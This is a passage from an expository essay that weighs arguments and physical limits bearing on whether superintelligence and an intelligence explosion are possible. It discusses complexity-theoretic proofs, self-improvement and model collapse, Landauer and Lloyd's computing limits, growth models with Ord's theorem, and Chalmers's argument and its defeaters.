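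They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The data are perfect, and consist of situations paired with things humans might do in them. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also very low. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of human-like behaviors, out of a set B of all possible behaviors. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

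Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by a power of n. Suppose 5 behaviors out of 100 are human-like, so that a random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², a program that succeeds 5.01 percent of the time is good enough.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings labeled 0 or 1 and promises that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems. With a fast learning method, Ingenia could train a program on some of the labeled strings and test it on fresh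 ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, so the learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. They infer that anything like a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof is flawed because its learning method has to work on any source of data that a fast program can generate, while Ingenia's method has to work only on data about people.

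Suppose a bank's computer adds a check digit to every account number. If the check digit is the last digit of the sum of the others, a learner can find the rule from a modest number of examples. If the digit comes from a good cipher with a secret key, a short, fast program can still compute it, but a learner could study a million examples and do no better than chance on the next one. So no fast method can learn every rule that a short, fast program can compute. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish whether any particular rule is hard to learn. Human behavior may be much easier to learn than a cipher.

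Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. Every step still holds if you replace human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same steps would even show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He also compares the case with SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy when every condition mentions at most two variables, so knowing only that it is hard in general isn't enough to tell whether a particular list is hard.

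Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard. Those concessions make the task easier, but requiring the method to work on arbitrary data makes it harder, so the result does not bound the difficulty of the real task.

To repair the proof, somebody would need to describe human behavior in precise mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn even for a system with well-chosen built-in assumptions. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning it is easy. The example of children suggests that the built-in assumptions matter a great deal, since children learn to behave like humans within about twenty years, with brains that evolution prepared for the job. Engineers may or may not find an equally good starting point.

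Even a repaired proof would only address whether a machine can imitate people. Superintelligence requires a machine to outperform people, which it could do without imitating them. For example, a machine that never makes arithmetic mistakes is better at arithmetic than one that does, even though it is less like a human.

### What a closed loop can gain

Some limits apply to self-improvement in particular. It seems that a program that rewrites itself without any outside information can't get out more than somebody put in. Algorithmic information theory makes this precise. The algorithmic information in an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program p takes no input and writes a successor, which writes another, and so on. One way to produce the nth successor is to run p and stop at number n, so

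K(nth successor) ≤ length of p + about log₂ n + a constant

If p is a billion bits long, its millionth successor can contain only about twenty bits more than p, plus a small fixed overhead.

The theorem is sound, but deriving a limit on intelligence from it requires the premise that ability can't grow much unless algorithmic information does, and that premise is false. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program that searched every possible game would play perfectly if it had time to finish. A complete table of the best moves therefore contains hardly any information beyond the rules, but anyone who had it would be the best player in the world. Similarly, a short program could list every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof, if one exists, would therefore contain hardly more information than the axioms, but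 mathematicians have not found one in more than 160 years.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether machines could build only machines simpler than themselves. He believed this was true below a critical size, but that above it the process "can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He never worked out what that size was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on whether a system can simulate its own workings, and they see no evidence that current language models can do this fully. They also prove that no procedure can tell, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. This is another worst-case result, and engineers can still test particular changes.

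A more practical danger for models that learn from their own output is what researchers call model collapse. According to the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, each generation loses some of the variety in the original data, and even a small share of machine-made data can cause this. Suppose 1 percent of the sentences a model generates mention badgers, and its successor learns only from 100 of those sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 mentions a badger, in which case neither the successor nor any of its descendants will learn about badgers. Mistakes can also build up, because each successor learns its predecessor's errors as if they were facts.

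An outside check changes this. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 proofs and gets 100 right. If its successor trains on all of them, 99 percent of its training examples are wrong. If a proof checker removes the failures first, every example is right, and the successor will probably do better than its predecessor. The checker is a fairly short program, so it adds little algorithmic information. It helps because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Experiments can do more, because they supply facts about the world that computation alone could not extract from the original program.

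The evidence so far is consistent with this view. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest source of feedback and a model's evaluation of its own work as the weakest. When nine language models refined literary translations in one of the surveyed studies, fluency improved more, and more consistently, than accuracy.

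Improvement without any outside check does seem to run into trouble, but AI developers don't have to work that way. In nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the system improves against an outside standard, and people audit the results. It is still unclear how much of AI research has reliable checks. A proof checker can't be used to decide which theorems are worth proving, and Chen and colleagues think humans are still involved partly because it is hard to choose what to work on.

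### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think, but denies that they could have thoughts we are unable to understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers," able to understand anything that anyone could understand. The idea comes partly from computing, where an ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If minds are like that, a machine could be faster than us and remember more, but we could follow any idea it had. Chalmers's machine is supposed to be as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, which could never understand calculus, however long it had. If the gap between the machine and us is also one of understanding, Deutsch's argument implies that such a machine is impossible.

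The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* cites the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith. Under this principle, a quantum computer could emulate every physical process if quantum mechanics is enough to describe reality. That would include the processes in a brain.

But Deutsch's step from computing to understanding is doubtful. A clerk with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, including one that ran a superintelligence, and still not understand its ideas. If the program needed a trillion operations for each word and the clerk did one per second, every word would take about 32,000 years. The universality of computers guarantees only that the clerk could eventually finish. Deutsch may still be right about understanding, since humans have come to understand a great deal that evolution never prepared them for, but the universality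 of computers doesn't prove it.

Even if Deutsch is right, the practical difference could still be enormous. A person who read the hypothetical 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to finish and would have forgotten most of it by then. A reader who was a thousand times faster and never slept would need two days. Both can understand the proof in Deutsch's sense, but only the faster reader could use it within a week.

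Kelly pointed out that speed would help less with work that has to wait for experiments. But a machine could be a superintelligence without having thoughts that differ in kind from ours. A machine that did a lifetime's worth of first-rate research in every field each month would qualify, even if people could eventually understand all of it.

### What a valid proof would have to show

Rapaport takes the proof for the halting problem as the model of an impossibility proof. Alan Turing supposed that some program could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop, and he derived a contradiction. A proof against superintelligence would likewise have to begin by supposing that a superintelligent machine exists. It would have to allow the machine to make mistakes and leave some questions unanswered, because the best humans do both. It would also have to cover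 methods of building the machine that nobody has thought of yet, just as Turing's proof covers programs that nobody has written.

A proof that superintelligence is impossible must not rule out human intelligence as well. Brains are finite, chaotic and prone to error, so none of those properties can make intelligence impossible. A skeptic could look for something that brains have and no machine could have, as Lucas and Penrose did. Otherwise, the skeptic would have to show that machines can reach the human level but not go far past it, which logic alone is unlikely to show. Suppose engineers built a machine that matched the best human in every field, then ran the same program on chips a thousand times faster. To rule out the faster machine, a skeptic would have to show from physics that nobody could build those chips.

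## What physics forbids and what it leaves open

Skeptics of superintelligence can cite real physical limits on how fast a chip can run and how much it can compute with a given supply of energy. But the known limits are so high that a machine could stay far below all of them and still be vastly more powerful than a brain. They do rule out a machine whose ability becomes infinite on a particular date, though growth could stop well short of infinity and still leave humans far behind.

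### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to spend energy whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 either way. Nobody can now tell from the cell what it used to hold. But the laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere. It survives in the random jostling of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

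E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A machine with the same budget could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where brain cells pass signals to one another. Each receives one signal every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Landauer's limit is seven million times the higher figure.

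This doesn't mean that a perfectly efficient 20-watt machine would be seven million times as capable as a brain, because a signal at a synapse is not equivalent to erasing one bit. The signal releases thousands of molecules and shifts the voltage of the receiving cell, and nobody knows how many bits the cell erases as a result. Carlsmith's main estimates use another unit, the floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. He thinks that 10¹⁵ of these a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10 percent. But he doesn't assume that the brain does arithmetic, and a multiplication on an ordinary chip erases many bits.

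Landauer's limit can still give a rough upper bound on the computation needed to imitate the brain. If every operation needed corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, 7 × 10²¹ operations a second are enough. Carlsmith thinks a bound of this kind probably holds, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A process in the brain might erase nothing and still take many operations to imitate.

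The limit applies only to steps that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a computer can always undo it. AND outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a computer can't recover the input from a 0 alone. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), describes such a machine as borrowing energy from a battery and returning it afterwards. So in principle there is no minimum amount of energy that a computation must use up, but in practice every computer makes errors and has to use energy to get rid of them.

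Objections based on the energy use of current machines are weaker. *Energetics of the brain and AI* quotes the claim that a computer equal to the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, close to the power consumption of all humanity, while the brain needs 10 watts. Closing that trillionfold gap would take about forty doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. But if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, as Carlsmith estimates, ten of Nvidia's V100 graphics processors, introduced in 2017, could do the arithmetic. At roughly 300 watts each, they would draw about 3 kilowatts, which is at least 150 times what the brain uses but still affordable. Carlsmith warns that the machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

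### Energy, distance and speed

Energy also limits speed. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. According to Lloyd, critics objected that he had misread the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a sounder version of the limit. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, whatever its design. Lloyd used this formula to calculate that a one-kilogram computer able to use all the energy in its mass could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

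Nobody is likely to build this computer. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this to 10³⁹ for a machine that works one step at a time.

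Such corrections hardly affect the argument about superintelligence. A V100 does about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second. Even if each one counts as ten thousand elementary steps, the lower of the two limits for ordinary matter is still more than 10²⁰ times higher. Engineering constraints may put most of that range out of reach, but a skeptic would have to identify them, because they don't follow from the quantum limit.

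The speed of light matters more for very large or very fast machines. A signal needs a third of a nanosecond to cross a ten-centimeter computer. In Lloyd's extreme machine, a bit could change billions of times in that interval, so the parts would have to work mostly on their own. If a single mind were spread across the galaxy, a signal would take tens of thousands of years to reach its far side. The limit leaves ample room at the scale of a data center, however. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 meters a second and takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain, and light covers 450 kilometers in that time.

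Physics rules out some intellectual feats. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. The mathematician Claude Shannon's rough estimate of the number of possible chess games is also 10¹²⁰. A program that played perfectly by examining every game in turn would need about as many operations as the universe can have performed so far. But a superintelligence only has to play better than people, which ordinary chess programs already do.

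### Heat, atoms and money

Engineers face practical problems long before they reach any of these limits. For decades they doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Thorstad gives several reasons why this trend is ending. Packing transistors more tightly pushes more energy through the same area, and at some point the chip overheats. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects begin to interfere with them. New chip factories cost billions of dollars each.

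Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large AI models run on cheaper hardware, made a stronger version of the argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He points out that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors make multiplying much more efficient but fetching only slightly more so, because data still has to travel across the chip. Memory now takes up almost all of the chip's area. Dettmers thinks that graphics processors reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.

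Dettmers combines this with the claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. If each step up in ability takes twice as much computing as the last, every step costs the same as long as the price of computing halves between steps. If the price stops falling, the tenth step after the current one costs about a thousand times as much. He concluded in December 2025 that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left."

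Dan Fu, an engineer at a company that rents out AI computing, replied that developers greatly underuse the chips they have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he expects better joint design of software and hardware to bring another tenfold gain. His employer would benefit if he were right. The two positions are compatible, since a tenfold gain from using chips properly can also happen only once.

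If Dettmers is right about chips, improving AI will become slower and more expensive, but it doesn't follow that superintelligence is impossible. Suppose chips never get any better and a program as capable as a good engineer needs 10 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data center could run 100,000 copies of it. Running 200,000 would require paying for a second data center, which is a serious obstacle, but a financial rather than a physical one. Lloyd made a similar distinction when he called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature."

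Dettmers also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her baby's if they were larger. That may be true, but digestion does not limit a computer's power supply. A one-gigawatt data center receives as much power as 50 million human brains.

Dettmers's forecast about pace has not done well so far. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came in the year after he wrote. Better software may explain more of it than additional chips do, but he also expected little from improving the transformer, the standard design for language models, which he called "close to physically optimal." The two years in his forecast run until the end of 2027.

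He rejects superintelligence itself because he takes it to assume that intelligence can improve itself "without bound." Some models of an intelligence explosion do include unbounded growth, but the definitions of superintelligence and of an intelligence explosion don't require it.

### The growth equation

Many of these models begin with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI, or more often its computing efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how much the pace changes as A grows. When r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and A grows exponentially.

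It is easiest to see what r does by looking at doublings. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings get slower, although they never stop. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time. If r is above 1, they get faster, and they do so quickly enough for A to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Years to grow about 1,000-fold | Years to grow about 1,000,000-fold | Years to reach infinity |
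|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 2,470 | never |
| 0.9 | 13.9 | 41.8 | never |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small change in r eventually makes an enormous difference, but it is hard to detect early on. The second doubling takes about 13 months if r is 0.9 and about 11 if r is 1.1. An estimate based on a few years of noisy data could easily put r above 1 when it is actually below, or the reverse.

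In the models that economists favor, r depends on two opposing effects, which Ord writes as r = 1 + λ − β. λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 percent with every doubling. With β at 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13 percent, so λ and β have to be measured to find out which case applies to AI.

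The value of r also depends on the choice of scale. Elo, the standard rating for chess players, is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and therefore exponentially in those odds, yet skeptics sometimes cite the linear gains as evidence of slow progress. Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponential resources has the same weakness, since progress that is linear on one reasonable scale may be exponential on another.

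A population forecast from 1960 shows the danger of taking the last column of the table literally. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to the growth of the human population, and it reached infinity in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people. Thorstad uses the example to warn against assuming that a period of rapid growth will continue indefinitely. More basically, the population could never have followed the curve to infinity, because even if every couple had wanted fifty children, those children would have needed years to grow up before having any of their own.

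### Solomonoff's example and Ord's theorem

Models of AI have the same fault. The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately began to produce further gains. But somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can contribute anything. Ord argues that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, largely determines whether singular growth is possible.

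Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, described the simplest case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

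By the end of year 4 the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

The example looks less plausible when we work through the numbers. After ten doublings, about a day and a half of the four years is left, and the next doubling takes 17 hours. After twenty, the next doubling takes one minute, in which the researchers have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

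Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a chip. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, but every later one also takes 3 months. After 4 years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed never becomes infinite.

Ord's theorem gives the general rule. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the amount of ability it adds. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

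ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges.

A sum converges if it approaches a finite total, as Solomonoff's approaches 4. It diverges to infinity if it eventually passes any given number. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … diverges, although it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the times and the gains both have finite totals, A stays below a fixed level however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and A passes every level within that period.

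Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If each generation is astronomically better than the last but the generation times shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, there is no singularity, because those times add up to infinity. If the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even when each generation adds less than the one before, with gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. How quickly the loop speeds up matters most, since the gains only have to avoid shrinking too fast.

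For real AI, the theorem makes a literal singularity very hard to believe in. Ord points out that the loops for improving AI vary enormously in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process might take decades. Improving the main training run of a language model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. He thinks each loop probably has some minimum time, and physics guarantees at least a tiny one. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, even a generation of a single elementary operation would take a one-kilogram machine about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds.

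### Fast growth without a singularity

A three-month minimum generation time removes the infinity from Solomonoff's example, but this does not refute the intelligence explosion. The computers are still 512 times as fast at year 5 as at the start, and over 500 million times as fast at year 10. They reach a thousandfold increase at year 5¼, only about fifteen months later than they would without the minimum.

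Growth can stay faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite if every generation takes the same time. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own ability to the total. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If a generation takes a year, ability reaches that last figure in the fifth year and stays finite in every later year. In the growth equation with r above 1, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity, but adding a fixed generation time to the model always prevents it.

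Evidence that growth is accelerating isn't evidence that it is singular. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never reach infinity. Showing that AI can't become infinitely capable therefore doesn't show that it can't become 310 times as capable in a year. To show that, a skeptic needs evidence about the size of the gains, the length of the loop or the height of the ceiling.

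Ord expects a ceiling and lists several things that might set it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. The solar system has only one star to draw energy from, and expansion to others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data may lack whole kinds of information, such as skills that people can't put into words. The first self-improving systems may also have flaws that stop their improvement early. An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions that began differently could end at different levels.

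Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine makes a mistake once in a hundred tasks, then once in a thousand, and finally never, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, though its reliability has only risen from 99 to 100 percent. Ord makes much the same point about METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

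He sketches a course he finds plausible. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and levels off. This path fits the definition of an intelligence explosion if the ceiling is far above the human level and the steep part is short, even though it contains no singularity.

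Ord doesn't claim to know how high the ceiling is or how short the generation time can become. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns that AI development could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

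## The reply that no barrier is known, and who must prove what

Physics leaves a great deal of room above the brain, and the supposed proofs from logic rest on doubtful premises. Many people therefore conclude that superintelligence is possible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains are intelligent, and they are physical objects, so physical objects can be intelligent.
2. Evolution built brains under limits on size, energy and signal speed that machines do not share.
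3. No known law of nature puts a ceiling on intelligence near the human level.
4. So superintelligence is possible.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives one of the clearest statements of the argument in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), before attacking the fears that people build on it. As he presents it, somebody who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle without first producing people, and there may likewise be minds that only people, or their machines, could build. Cegłowski expects some natural limit on intelligence, but says nobody knows whether it is twice the human level or sixty thousand times that level.

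Google DeepMind plans on a similar basis. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans. It lists the possibility that AI could speed up its own development as a separate assumption.

### Testing the premises

Some philosophers deny that anything except a living brain could be intelligent. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) attributes such a view to John Searle and Colin McGinn. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence by behavior alone. A machine that cured cancer would change the world whether or not it understood anything. Even if the brain relies on an exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same one. A nonphysical soul would be harder to copy. Chalmers sees little evidence that the brain needs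 one to produce behavior, but he doesn't consider the question settled.

The first premise still doesn't prove that people can build human-level intelligence. Similarly, the Sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible, but not that anybody can build a fusion power station. To close this gap, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

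Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it was easy. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was would live on one of those planets. Octopuses are better evidence, because they became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of evolution. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers took the problem seriously enough to rely mainly on a different argument, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate a brain in detail.

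The second premise is true. The size of the human brain is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and data centers don't have that limit. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, transistors run at tens of millions of times the speed of neurons. But one transistor does a far simpler job than one neuron, and running a bad program faster doesn't make its answers better. The premise shows that machines can have more of certain resources than brains have, but not how much intelligence those resources would produce.

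Chalmers replies that speed and numbers would matter a great deal even if no program could be cleverer than a brain. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That being would have to think nearly 160 million times faster than they did. Even a thousandfold speed-up would cut the same thinking to less than two days. But the project also needed uranium and plutonium, which were produced in enormous factories, and faster thinkers would still have had to wait for these materials.

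As for the third premise, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on intelligence were just above the human level. Humans are the first species on Earth to build a civilization, and evolution has had little time to improve them since. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who rejects much of Chalmers's argument, agrees that the minimum intelligence needed for civilization is unlikely to be the maximum possible. Cegłowski suggests that human intelligence may be a compromise, and that a much smarter mind might be useless for some other reason, such as despair. Nobody has given much reason to believe this, although it can't be ruled out.

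The argument therefore makes the possibility of superintelligence very plausible but doesn't prove it, because the third premise covers only *known* laws and a proof would have to cover unknown ones too. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers tried to establish something stronger, that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

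1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters." "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't make the children more intelligent by getting better at reproduction. Brain simulation has the same limit, since a more accurate copy of a person is no cleverer than the person. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning method or train for longer, and Chalmers expects that some method of this kind will work. His argument for the third premise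 depends on the thesis that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, which he calls the argument's most crucial assumption.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as nuclear war, and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines don't want to take the next step, or when somebody stops them. An AI+ might, for example, decide that building a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely, but he isn't confident that a ban would hold. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't block the research, because a foreign power might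 then develop the technology first.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading the argument would be nearly worthless, because anyone can predict that they will be a millionaire by Friday if nothing prevents it.

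Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly than that. If intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, or if each improvement leads to a much smaller one, his argument is wrong, and he can't excuse that as a defeater. He calls problems like these structural obstacles. He also allows for correlation obstacles, where machines become ever better at programming, say, without becoming much better at science or anything else people care about.

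But Pigliucci's complaint has some force for resources. Suppose an AI+ knows how to build its successor, but the training would take more electricity than the world produces. If we say that the machine has the capacity but lacks the electricity, Chalmers's argument survives even though no superintelligence ever appears, whereas if we say that it never had the capacity, the argument fails. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits could count either as defeaters or as limits on capacity. Many skeptics base their doubts on chips, power and factories. If all of those count as defeaters, Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with nearly everything these skeptics expect.

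### Seven possible bottlenecks

The futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore and his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered all seven in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They assume that somebody has already built a human-level machine that understands its own design, and ask what could stop it from leading to machines 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a human.

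| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Governments and companies would pay for such a machine whatever the state of the economy |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster experiments |
| Complicated software | The machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Scarce hardware | This would slow the early stages, until hardware became cheaper |
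| Bandwidth | Machines can divide up the research, so they would seldom have to wait for one another |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that a thousandfold speed-up would come first |

Later events have supported their reply about investment. They admitted in 2011 that investors were putting little money into human-level AI, but they expected a boom like the one that built the internet. Even a skeptical paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), counted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

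Loosemore and Goertzel point out that laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive. They argue that it would be an odd coincidence if these laboratories had also reached the limit of how fast experiments can be done, so extra scientists would probably find quicker methods. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but their argument requires up to a thousandfold improvement. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however many doctors run it. More intelligent doctors might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but they would first have to check it against patients who had lived or died. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that nobody can fully understand this limit in advance.

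The replies also depend on each other. The reply to the problem of complicated software is that the machine can use faster hardware, and the reply to scarce hardware is that prices will fall. If chips stop getting cheaper, as Dettmers expects, both replies become weaker.

Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that there is "no good reason to believe" that such a machine won't lead to an explosion. A few paragraphs later, they write that the explosion is "very probably coming." The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If each of Sandberg's seven limits had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping an explosion, each limit alone would be unlikely to stop it, but the chance of getting past all seven would be only 48 percent. Sandberg said that many more limits could be suggested, and five more of the same kind would lower the chance to 28 percent.

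They also weaken the prediction by counting a climb that takes a century as "an explosion of sorts." Many people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen would accept this weaker prediction.

### When finding no barrier counts as evidence

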